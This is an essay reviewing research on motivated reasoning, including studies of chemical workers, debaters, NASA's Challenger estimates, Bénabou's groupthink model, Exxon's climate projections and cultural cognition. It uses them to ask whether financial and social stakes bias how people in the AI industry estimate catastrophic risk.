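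The managers increased their exposure to housing during the boom, especially by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones, and their property investments did significantly worse than those of the other groups. They were particularly aggressive in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger than in New York. Large bonuses could explain some of the buying, but the analysts probably received bonuses too, so comparing the two groups helps account for this. The managers also don't seem to have bought more cautiously relative to their incomes.

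This is good evidence against strategic misstatement, because people don't usually make decisions about their own houses to support a claim they don't believe. It is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. They also couldn't see whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing stocks. A manager's decisions about their own house also reveal little about what they thought of mortgages for poor borrowers, the riskiest part of the business.

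In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues removed the problem of selection by assigning the financial interest at random. They gave pairs of students the papers from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was claiming $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement, with real money depending on the result. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for being close, which gave them a financial reason to predict honestly.

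When students knew their roles before they read the papers, those playing the motorcyclist predicted awards about $18,500 higher than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Both groups read the same papers and ended up with the same interests, so the order shouldn't have mattered. The students who knew their roles first seem to have read the case with their own side in mind and then been unable to undo that bias.

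In a later review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein report that asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating cut the gap in predictions from about $22,000 to about $5,000. This fits Kunda's account of the death penalty research, where people became less biased when they imagined the opposite result. It may also help explain why Islam's facts about Covid didn't counteract the voucher. The facts made students more worried, but nothing prompted them to look for faults in their own reasons for going to the café.

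### Workers who took warnings seriously

Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, found that workers took warnings about the materials they handle seriously. We would not expect this if people usually denied the dangers of their jobs. The study showed each of more than 300 chemical workers a warning label for one of four substances and told them that the substance would replace the chemicals they currently used. The workers estimated their yearly risk of injury before and after seeing the label, and said how much extra pay they would want. Viscusi (1996) gives the averages in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*.

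| Substance on the label | Estimated yearly risk before | Estimated yearly risk after | Extra yearly pay wanted (1982 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking soda | 12% | 6% | $0 |
| Chloroacetophenone, which irritates the eyes | 10% | 18% | $1,919 |
| Asbestos | 9% | 26% | $2,996 |
| TNT | 10% | 31% | $5,158 |

The workers' risk estimates moved in the right direction each time. Those who expected to handle baking soda lowered theirs to 6%, the actual accident rate in the chemical industry that year. Of those who saw the label for TNT, 73% said they would quit if they received no extra pay.

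However, the workers had little reason to deny the danger. They hadn't yet agreed to handle the new substance, so they had no decision to justify, whereas Akerlof and Dickens were describing people who had already taken the job. The workers could also use the danger to ask for more money, so it was in their interest to take the label seriously. The survey was hypothetical too, and a worker who says he would quit over TNT may not do so when he needs his wages for rent.

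Evidence from real jobs answers some of these doubts. Viscusi and O'Connor cite earlier research in which workers saw more danger in industries that were more dangerous. They describe people taking jobs whose risks they don't fully understand, learning about the risks from experience, and quitting if the pay isn't good enough. Robinson, in *Worker Responses to Occupational Risk of Cancer*, compared workers' own reports of health hazards with an index of cancer risk based on the chemicals in their workplaces. The two were strongly correlated, and workers exposed to hazards were more likely to quit. These findings suggest that people can learn about the risks they face. But if the most worried workers leave, the rest will look complacent even if nobody has denied the risk, which makes their beliefs harder to interpret.

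Economists have also looked for extra pay in dangerous jobs, which workers who denied the danger wouldn't ask for. Viscusi's *Job Safety* puts this extra pay at about $245 billion a year in the United States, in 2004 dollars. Dorman and Boden's *Risk without reward* calls the idea that wages fully compensate workers for danger a myth. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reports that studies generally find extra pay for the risk of death, but that the evidence for other injuries is mixed. This doesn't settle how common denial is, because pay also depends on things like workers' compensation for injuries and whether people who mind danger less take the dangerous jobs.

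Even when workers do underestimate a danger, they may just be used to it. Seabury and colleagues describe research in which construction workers underestimated the risks of their routine tasks and overestimated those of unfamiliar ones. In a survey of 915 workers on Norwegian oil platforms, respondents associated danger more with disasters and major accidents than with their everyday work. This makes it hard to infer a financial motive from an AI engineer's calm, because someone who works with AI models every day may stop finding them alarming through familiarity alone.

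### How large the effect is

Islam's question about infections gives a rough measure of how much money can shift an estimate. After allowing for the general change over the two weeks, the large voucher lowered students' average answer from about 21% to about 17.5%. If the answers are treated as probabilities, the odds fell by a factor of about 1.2. Thaler's experiment on political news, where the motive was party loyalty, produced a bias of about the same size.

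Smokers provide a comparison with a larger personal stake. Viscusi describes a survey of 206 people in which smokers on average put the chance that smoking kills a smoker at 47%, while non-smokers put it at 56%. The odds differ by a factor of about 1.4, and part of that difference may be a selection effect. Both averages were well above the scientific estimate of 18–36%, but the smokers, who had a reason to play down the danger, were closer to it.

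Dividing the odds by 1.2 would lower an estimate of AI risk from 20% to about 17%, and dividing them by 1.4 would lower it to about 15%. Neither shift comes close to explaining the gap between people who give estimates like Hinton's and people who give estimates like LeCun's. Going from 20% to 0.01% means dividing the odds by about 2,500, which would take more than forty shifts by a factor of 1.2. Over a career, people have many chances to interpret evidence in a way that suits them, so the shifts could add up, but none of these studies followed anyone long enough to find out whether they do.

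A $12 voucher is also a much smaller stake than a career or a fortune, and it isn't clear how the bias changes with the amount of money. Orhun and colleagues found larger changes among people in greater danger, which suggests that higher stakes produce more bias. An experiment that Dickens describes suggests the opposite. Adults told children not to play with an attractive toy, threatening some with severe punishment and others with mild. Weeks later, when the threat was gone, the children who had faced the mild threat were less likely to play with the toy. The usual explanation is that the severe threat was reason enough to leave the toy alone, whereas the other children had to persuade themselves that they didn't want it. By the same logic, an engineer on an enormous salary may be able to justify the work by the money and have no need to lower their risk estimate, while a modestly paid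 one needs to believe that the work is safe.

The evidence suggests that money and fear lower risk estimates, usually by a modest amount. The effect of very large stakes is unknown. A bias of the size researchers have measured could matter to someone whose estimate is already close to their risk tolerance, but it is too small to make an alarmed person unworried.

### A danger to everyone

Most of these studies concern dangers that people could do something about. A worker who underestimates the danger of a machine may lose a hand, so workers have a good reason to judge the danger accurately. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, and one engineer can do very little to prevent it.

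Suppose an engineer thinks that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10%, and that quitting would cut that chance by one part in a million. Viscusi reports that the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs implies they value a life at about $5 million. At that rate, the personal safety the engineer would gain by quitting is worth about 50 cents. In Akerlof and Dickens's model, quitting corresponds to buying safety equipment, and the price is the engineer's salary. An engineer who cares only about their own safety therefore has almost no use for an accurate estimate, so even a little fear is enough to make denial the better choice.

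An engineer who cares about everyone would weigh the same numbers very differently, because reducing a 10% risk to about eight billion people by a millionth would save about 800 lives on average. Accepting that figure would give the engineer a strong reason to quit, so an engineer who wants to stay has a strong reason to doubt it. The altruistic students in Islam's experiment were in a similar position on a much smaller scale, and they played down the danger the most. If the same thing happens in AI, the most conscientious people in the industry may be especially prone to bias. Islam's comparison is only suggestive, though, because he randomly assigned the vouchers but not the altruism.

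Fear alone can't explain why people in the AI industry would give lower risk estimates than people outside it. A catastrophe would kill lawyers as well as AI engineers, so both have the same reason to avoid thinking about it. Any gap would have to come from something only the engineers have, such as a salary from AI work or a sense of responsibility for the outcome.

The conditions that kept the chemical workers' beliefs accurate are also missing in AI. Factory workers see colleagues get hurt and can revise their beliefs, but there is no past human extinction to learn from. A worker who recognises a danger can ask for more pay, but most people whom AI endangers have no part in setting an AI engineer's salary. The home purchases that Cheng and colleagues studied have no close equivalent either. An employee who keeps shares in an AI company may expect it to make money, but the shares would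 be worthless after human extinction, so keeping them reveals little about how likely the employee thinks extinction is.

A few people could change the risk by much more than a millionth. If the head of an AI company could cut it from 10% to 9% by delaying a product for a year, the added personal safety would be worth about $50,000 to them, at the value of life implied by ordinary workers' pay. A rich executive would probably value their own life more, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with the fortune a founder can make from a successful AI company.

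## Professions and organisations

The people who run AI companies have much larger stakes than the participants in most of these experiments. Many of them are also experts, which might protect them from motivated reasoning, since someone who has spent years learning to weigh a certain kind of evidence should be harder to mislead. But if Kunda is right that people believe what they want only when they can build a respectable case for it, experts may be better at building one.

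### Experts and their employers

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, of the University of California, published a study of review articles on passive smoking. A review article summarises the research on a question, so its authors have to decide which studies to include and what they show overall. Barnes and Bero found 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 in two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings. According to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, the odds of concluding that passive smoking is harmless were 88 times higher for reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry. If 10% of the independent reviews had found no harm, for example, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91% of the industry-linked ones did.

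This is far larger than the factor of about 1.2 in Islam's and Thaler's experiments, but it probably has several causes. Tobacco companies could hire scientists who already doubted the danger, and scientists could write what their sponsors wanted to read. Some may also have persuaded themselves. Very few of the reviews were systematic, with fixed rules for finding and assessing studies, so most authors had ample room to reach a convenient conclusion. Three quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had paid for them.

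Toxicologists have less reason to please a sponsor when answering a survey than when doing sponsored research. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic gave the same questionnaire to 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than toxicologists in universities or government did. (The full 1992 version of the study lists Neil as Kraus.)

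The industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than other toxicologists that animal tests in general predict effects on humans. But when a test had found that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to humans. General distrust of animal tests can't explain this. They seem to have held unwelcome results to a higher standard, as the heavy coffee drinkers did in Kunda's study of caffeine. Another possible explanation is that cancer tests often use very high doses, which could give a specialist good reason to doubt positive results in particular, but toxicologists in universities knew about the doses too.

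The Portland residents, by contrast, trusted animal tests much more once the tests had found cancer. People with no stake in the chemical industry aren't necessarily neutral judges of it.

Surveys in Britain and Canada also found that toxicologists' views differed by employer. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* reports that British toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in academia. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that Canadian toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their employer, gender and worldview. The difference between employers is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may arise because people who like chemicals are more willing to work for chemical companies. Comparisons of AI researchers in industry and academia have the same problem. Neil and colleagues also found that a high proportion of toxicologists doubted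 the animal and bacterial tests on which their science depends. They call the bias "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". Experts on AI risk agree even less about what would count as a good test.

Sharing a profession doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Science or Science Fiction?*, Lefsrud and Meyer (2012) analysed survey responses about climate change from 1,077 engineers and geoscientists who belonged to the professional association of Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry. They found five positions on how to explain climate change and what to do about it, which a University of Alberta article describes.

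| Position | Cause of climate change | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto activists (the largest group) | Human activity | Regulate, and keep to the Kyoto Protocol on emissions |
| Nature is overwhelming | Natural cycles | Little would make any difference |
| Fatalists | Natural and human | Nothing would work |
| Economic responsibility (under 10%) | Natural and human | Protect the economy above all |
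| Regulation activists (the smallest group) | Several causes | Cut and regulate emissions |

The largest group blamed human activity for climate change, even though many Albertans depend on oil, so working near an industry doesn't force people to defend it. But many others with similar training disagreed. The small group that put the economy first was especially ready to claim expertise and criticise opponents. The regulation activists also presented themselves as experts and came across as adversarial. Both groups used their claims to expertise to argue their case, but those claims didn't settle the disagreement.

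The survey can't establish whether oil jobs changed anyone's mind, because it was conducted only once, after respondents had chosen their careers. Most engineers aren't climate scientists, so some may have been wrong simply because they didn't know the research. Lefsrud also found that people who disagreed about the causes of climate change could still form a coalition in favour of action.

### Coming to believe one's own case

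Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, avoided the selection problem by studying people who don't choose what they argue for. Organisers of international debating competitions randomly assign teams to support or oppose a motion, then give them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters at the start of four competitions and again just before and just after each debate.

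Each time, the debaters judged how likely factual statements were to be true, and could win money for accuracy. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For example, debaters on a motion to regret the introduction of free movement within the European Union judged how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free zone did their country more harm than good.

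Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side more inclined to believe the facts that suited it. They also differed by about 6 points on how likely one side was to win most of the debates in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Everybody knew that the organisers had assigned the sides at random, so being told to defend a motion was no evidence that it was right.

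The debaters then spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments. They did take these in. At the two online competitions, the average number of opposing arguments they could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Yet the gap in factual beliefs only fell to about 5 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the gap in confidence didn't shrink at all. In the online competitions, about 80% of the remaining gap in factual beliefs lasted until the end of the qualifying rounds on the second day.

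By contrast, the gap in factual beliefs between left-wing and right-wing debaters shrank from 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 afterwards. All of them had just argued for their assigned side, which for many meant arguing against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that a disagreement persists when something keeps reinforcing people's reasons to argue for one side. A job can reinforce those reasons every working day.

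The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among the less experienced debaters and about 4 among the more experienced, but the gap in confidence was the same for both groups. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The judges, who were mostly experienced debaters, predicted the bias before the debates and overestimated its effect on factual beliefs.

One cause was lopsided preparation. On average, people thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and then failed to allow for having looked harder on one side. This accounted for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs, so there were other causes too.

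If the answers centred on 50%, a gap of 7 points means that arguing for a side changed the odds by a factor of about 1.15, which is close to the effect of Thaler's political messages. The shift is small, but it took only fifteen minutes. The head of an AI company may spend years assuring investors, recruits and regulators that the company's work is safe. A safety campaigner may spend as long arguing the opposite, and should be prone to the same bias in the other direction. The competitions lasted only two days, so it isn't known whether the effect grows over a career. Schwardmann and colleagues think that sellers may well become too optimistic about their own products. They cite research on financial advisers who put their own money into the poorly performing funds that paid them commission.

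### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew on any one flight at around 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman asked where they had got their "fantastic faith in the machinery". By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers had been about right.

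NASA paid both the managers and the engineers, so a NASA salary can't explain this disagreement. The gap is also much larger than the biases that Islam and Thaler measured. The managers may have had a greater stake in keeping to the launch schedule, or they may have been further from the evidence. They also may not have believed their own figure, and gave it because a programme expected to kill a crew every hundred flights would have been hard to defend in public. The two figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

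### How denial spreads through a group

The economist Roland Bénabou quotes Feynman's figures at the start of *Groupthink* (2008), an early version of a paper on how whole organisations come to ignore bad news. The published version (Bénabou, 2013) starts from the fact that people feel hope or dread about the future. Someone who hears bad news about a project can therefore accept it or ignore it for comfort, which is much the same choice that Akerlof and Dickens's workers face. Bénabou's new idea is that the better choice for one person depends on what everyone else does.

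In a simplified example, five partners are working on a risky project. Each partner who pushes ahead adds 2 to every partner's final result if the project is sound, but subtracts 4 if it is flawed. The effort of pushing ahead counts as a loss of 1 for that partner. All five then see the same warning that the project is flawed. Those who accept the warning stop work. Those who ignore it carry on, believing that the project is sound and that everyone will gain 10. Suppose that the hope or dread each partner feels in the meantime is worth 30% of the result they expect.

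| The other four | The fifth partner | Effort | Final result | Hope or dread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the warning | Accepts it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the warning | Ignores it | −1 | −4 | +3 | −2 |
| Ignore the warning | Accepts it | 0 | −16 | −4.8 | −20.8 |
| Ignore the warning | Ignores it | −1 | −20 | +3 | −18 |

If the other four accept the warning, the fifth partner does better by accepting it too. But if the other four ignore it, the fifth will lose at least 16 anyway. Accepting the warning would then mean dreading a loss that the fifth can't prevent, so ignoring it is the better choice even though it makes the final result worse. Bénabou calls this principle Mutually Assured Delusion. Two groups of identical people with identical evidence can end up with opposite beliefs, and no member of either group would gain by departing from the group's belief.

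Denial spreads in this way only if it harms other people. When a player on a losing football team ignores the score and keeps running, the team's chances improve. The other players then have less to dread, and so less reason to deceive themselves.

The partners in the example fool themselves completely. In Bénabou's main version of the model, people know that they tend to ignore bad news, so they can't fully trust their own optimism. Let *q* be the probability they gave to the project being sound before the warning. Let *G* be what each person gains if everyone pushes ahead with a sound project, *D* what each loses if everyone pushes ahead with a flawed one, and *k* the share of a person's result that depends on the others. A group can then settle into either realism or denial, provided hope and dread matter to the right degree, if

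(1 − *q*)(*G* + *D*) < *kD*

For the five partners, *G* is 10, *D* is 20 and *k* is 4/5. If they originally thought the project was 90% likely to be sound, the left side is 3 and the right side is 16, so the condition holds. The condition fails if people's results depend mainly on their own choices, because the others' denial then does them little harm.

Bénabou uses the same reasoning to explain why beliefs pass down a hierarchy. Workers can lose their jobs if their manager ignores a warning, so the manager's denial gives them a lot to dread and a strong reason to join in. A worker who ignores a warning does the manager little harm, so the workers' denial has little effect on the manager. If the imbalance is large enough, the workers face facts or deny them depending on which the manager does.

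This may also explain why organisations treat dissenters badly even when they would benefit from listening. Once people have committed to a project, a colleague who repeats a warning only spoils their hopes. But before any bad news arrives, the group would gain from a rule that protects dissenters, because people have less reason to ignore a warning they are sure to hear again. Bénabou sees this as a reason for whistle-blower protections and official devil's advocates.

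The Challenger case doesn't fit very well with the idea that beliefs pass down from leaders. If they did, the engineers should have come to share their managers' confidence, but they estimated the risk of failure to be a thousand times higher. Perhaps people who handled the parts found the warnings harder to ignore. Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied motivated reasoning across a whole firm or market, so he relies mostly on case studies. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved out of it. Like the securitization managers who bought homes, they seem to have sincerely believed in what they were doing.

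Two of Bénabou's other examples concern experts who had the technical knowledge they needed but were still too optimistic. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts at banks understood fairly well what would happen to mortgage securities if house prices fell, but they thought a fall was very unlikely, even after prices had started dropping across the country. Choi and Lou found that mutual fund managers traded more confidently after a year of beating the market but no less confidently after a year of trailing it.

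### Rival AI developers

Bénabou wrote about organisations such as banks and NASA, so applying his model to AI is an inference. If several companies were competing to build superintelligence and a failure at any of them could harm everyone, they would meet his central condition, because each company that ignored a warning would make the future worse for the others. They would also resemble the enterprises he considers most prone to collective denial, which use new and complex technology and are likely to make large profits but have a small chance of disaster.

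Another risk factor is being unable to escape the harm. An employee can leave an AI company but would still be exposed to a catastrophe that reaches everyone. Bénabou gives global warming as an example of a problem that one person has little power to affect. Competition could strengthen the temptation to dismiss a warning. In the example, a partner who accepts the warning saves everyone 4 by stopping. But a company that expects its rivals to build the same system anyway may think that stopping would save almost nothing, so accepting the warning would bring dread and hardly any benefit.

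It is less clear that AI companies meet the other conditions. Bénabou's partners all see the same warning, whereas AI companies keep much of their evidence private. One company may be calm only because it hasn't seen another's test results. His partners also share the proceeds of a joint project, while rival companies take business from each other, which gives them a reason other than denial to keep going. Hope and dread must also matter enough. If they were worth less than about 19% of the expected result, each partner in the example would accept the warning whatever the others did. Nobody knows what the figure would be for people who run AI companies.

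Even a group that met every condition could settle into realism instead of denial. Amodei and Musk both run AI companies, and their high risk estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole industry is in denial. If beliefs pass down from leaders, staff should take the danger about as seriously as the head of their company does. But that pattern alone wouldn't confirm the model. Bénabou cites work by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it, so a company could have uniform beliefs without anyone having changed their mind.

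### What Exxon's scientists predicted

The oil company Exxon (ExxonMobil since 1999) is a counterexample to the idea that a large financial stake distorts every estimate made inside a company. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviews 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists. It compares the 16 temperature projections they contain, dating from 1977 to 2003, with the temperatures later observed.

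Ten of the 16 projections matched the later temperatures within the margin of error. Of the other six, four predicted too little warming and two predicted too much. Other ways of counting put the share of accurate projections as high as 83%. On average, the company's scientists predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists did. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% means a perfect match and zero means no better than assuming temperatures would stay the same. The company's projections averaged 67%. The predictions that NASA's James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

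The company's leaders told the public something different. In 2000, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists didn't understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2005, he talked on television about sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. In 2013, his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have a stake, which they disclose. Both have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil company shares. The study also covers only the internal documents that have become public, partly through journalists' investigations of the company. But five of the 12 documents with projections were papers in scientific journals, and anyone can compare the projections with the temperature record.

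Exxon's scientists stayed realistic while their leaders publicly expressed doubt, just as NASA's engineers stayed realistic while their managers were confident. The documents don't show whether Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, believed what he said. He may have misstated the evidence for strategic reasons, or he may have discounted his own company's research. Either way, anyone who judged Exxon's private knowledge by his statements would have been wrong.

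Several things also helped the scientists stay accurate. They worked with academics on most of the models the company built or ran itself, they published in journals where outsiders could criticise their work, and they were predicting temperatures, which could later be checked against measurements. Predicting a rise in temperature is easier than judging how much harm it will do. An AI company's researchers can make similarly testable predictions about what the next model will be able to do, but not about human extinction.

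## Identity and cultural worldviews

Many people who doubt climate science have no financial stake in oil. They may still have a social one, because a person whose friends all reject climate science could lose some of them by accepting it. The best-known theory of how such loyalties affect people's sense of danger is *cultural cognition*, the thesis that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. If it applies to AI, people with no financial stake in the technology could still have a motive for a low risk estimate, or for a high one.

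### What each worldview fears

The theory began with the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who published *Risk and Culture* in 1982. They argued that calling something dangerous also blames the people who do it and gives others a reason to stop them. Members of a group therefore see danger in behaviour that breaks the group's rules and overlook it in behaviour the group depends on. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan borrows Douglas's example of the ancient Israelites, who believed that God would punish disobedience with fever, blight and mildew. He suggests that a group with a similar outlook in Manhattan today might blame floods and fires on big business and people who buy too much.

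Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Grid" is how much rank, sex or family determines what a person may do, and "group" is how much people depend on one another. Kahan and his collaborators turned these into two survey scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. For each end of each scale, the table gives a statement that people there tend to agree with and the theory's prediction of how they react to a warning that an industry is dangerous.

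| Worldview | Typical statement | Reaction to the warning | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | "The women's rights movement has gone too far." | Dismissive | It sounds like an accusation against people in authority |
| Egalitarianism | "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society." | Receptive | They see industry as a source of unfair inequality |
| Individualism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | Dismissive | It would lead to restrictions on business |
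| Communitarianism | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." | Receptive | They see industry as selfish |

The full questionnaire has 30 such statements, and a short version has 12. A person's answers give them a score on each scale, and the scores together place them at a point on a map. Karl Dake had earlier used a separate scale for each worldview, so the same person could come out as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. The theory then made no clear prediction about what that person would fear. Kahan's scales prevent this by putting the two worldviews at opposite ends of one scale.

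These worldviews relate to which risks people worry about, not how timid they are. Kahan imagines a cowboy who resents outside interference but expects everyone on his ranch to know their place. The cowboy isn't concerned about the methane from his cows, but he worries a good deal about the harm unconventional behaviour might do to society. An egalitarian might have the opposite worries.

Kahan developed the statements by interviewing Americans, and he suspects they would work poorly elsewhere if they were only translated. A complaint about "welfare cheats" may not mean the same thing to a Swede as it does to an American. This limits the statements' usefulness for research on AI, since the people who build it come from many countries.

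Douglas and Wildavsky thought people held beliefs about risk because those beliefs supported their way of life. Critics objected that this treats a group as if it could plan what its members think. Kahan's answer is *identity-protective cognition*, or motivated reasoning that aims to protect a person's standing in a group. This explanation assumes only that individuals want to stay on good terms with the people around them.

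*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) argues that such reasoning can make sense for the individual. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so being wrong doesn't hurt that citizen, while disagreeing with friends and colleagues can do a great deal of harm. If everyone reasons this way, though, the public may take too long to agree on a danger that threatens all of them. An AI engineer who can barely change the chance of a catastrophe has the same incentives.

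Some cultural theorists locate worldviews in institutions instead of people. Steve Rayner thought individuals take on the outlook of whatever setting they are in, so the same person might see danger differently at work and at home. Kahan doubts this but proposes testing it by moving people at random between places such as nuclear plants, universities and trading floors to see whether their beliefs about risk change. If Rayner were right, a worried academic who joined an AI company would become less worried about AI while at work, whereas Kahan's view implies that the company would mostly attract people who were already calm.

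### White men and nanotechnology

American surveys have long found that white men worry less than women and minorities about dangers as different as pollution, handguns and red meat, a pattern researchers call the "white male effect". *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman et al., 2007) argues that several obvious explanations are inadequate. Education doesn't account for the effect, since the gap between men and women exists even among scientists who assess risks for a living. A caring role might make women more cautious, but it wouldn't explain why African-American men are roughly as worried as women. Feeling powerless explains only part of the difference.

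The researchers surveyed 1,800 Americans to test whether worldviews explained the rest. They reasoned that white men who believe in a traditional social order have the most to lose from warnings about industry, because their status comes from authority in industry and government. Women with the same beliefs would get their status more from their role at home. The results fitted this well. Once the researchers accounted for hierarchical and individualistic worldviews, race no longer predicted worry about the environment. Sex no longer predicted it either, once they allowed for the extreme scepticism of hierarchical white men. They found the same pattern in worry about guns.

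So what looked like a trait of white men in general came from one group of them. But this finding comes from a survey taken at one time, and researchers can't assign worldviews at random, so it can't show that identity protection caused the men's beliefs. Hierarchical men may read different newspapers and know different things, which would make their beliefs fit their values anyway.

An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, partly answered this objection. About 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so most had no established opinion to defend. Kahan and his colleagues gave some of about 1,850 people a balanced account of its risks and benefits and gave the others no information. Without information, people with opposing worldviews thought much the same, and about 61% expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. Among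 those who read the account, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians expected this.

This striking split doesn't prove that anyone was protecting their standing in a group, since few people can have known what their friends thought of nanotechnology. A reader who believes that companies usually hide the dangers of new products could apply that belief to nanotechnology and reach a gloomy conclusion in good faith.

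In the same study, the few participants who already knew about nanotechnology liked it more than the others did, but giving people information about it didn't reassure them in general. Those who claimed to know about nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and guns, which knowledge of nanotechnology couldn't explain. They tended to be people with hierarchical and individualistic values, who were more likely both to take an interest in the technology and to approve of it. Early enthusiasts for AI may likewise have been unworried before they learned how it worked, so the confidence of technical people may be less reassuring than it seems.

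Worldviews may also affect whom people regard as an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed 1,500 Americans the photograph and impressive credentials of a fictional scientist, with an extract from his book that described a danger as either high or low. When he warned about climate change, most egalitarian communitarians accepted him as a trustworthy expert and most hierarchical individualists didn't. When he played the danger down, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him. If people decide who is an expert in this way, each side can sincerely believe that most experts agree with it. However, someone with firm prior beliefs may have a legitimate reason to doubt a scientist who contradicts them, as with any surprising source.

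### Whether better reasoners are more biased

In a study of 1,540 American adults, *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), Kahan and his colleagues found that hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed most about climate change when they scored well on science and arithmetic. Hierarchical individualists with high scores were less worried than those with low scores, while egalitarian communitarians with high scores were slightly more worried. If people disagreed because they didn't understand the science, the gap should have been smallest among the high scorers.

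Kahan took this to mean that clever people use their abilities to defend what their group believes. In 2013, he and his colleagues tested this more directly in the motivated numeracy experiment, which gave 1,111 Americans a problem that is easy to get wrong. In one version, people saw the results of a skin cream trial and had to decide whether those who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't.

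| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants didn't see the last column. People did better without the cream, but one has to compare the proportions to see this. At a glance the cream seems to work, since far more of its users got better than got worse, and 223 is much bigger than 107. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

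Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime fell or rose in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. In the skin cream version, numerate people did much better than less numerate people, whatever their politics. In the gun version, people did better when the right answer suited their politics, and this advantage was larger among the more numerate, at about 45 percentage points compared with 25. Kahan suggests that everyone's first impression of the table is wrong, and that numerate people who like that impression stop there, while those who dislike it do the arithmetic and discover the mistake.

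This result became famous partly because it is discouraging. If it were general, expertise would make motivated reasoning about AI worse, but it has held up badly. The psychologists Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate it while testing a way to reduce bias. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's own blog, questioned whether their study was close enough to the original to count as a replication.

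That defence doesn't work for the later tests. Persson and colleagues registered their plans in advance and used a sample large enough to detect the effect, but did not find that numerate people were more biased (*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, 2021). Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported a similar result in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023). A probability sample, which draws people at random from the population, represents the public better than the volunteers on whom much of this research relies.

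Different prior beliefs could also explain the original result. A supporter of gun control probably already believes that banning concealed handguns reduces crime, and would naturally recheck a table that seemed to show otherwise. Kahan's participants differed in both their politics and their prior beliefs about guns, so the experiment couldn't show which made them recheck the table.

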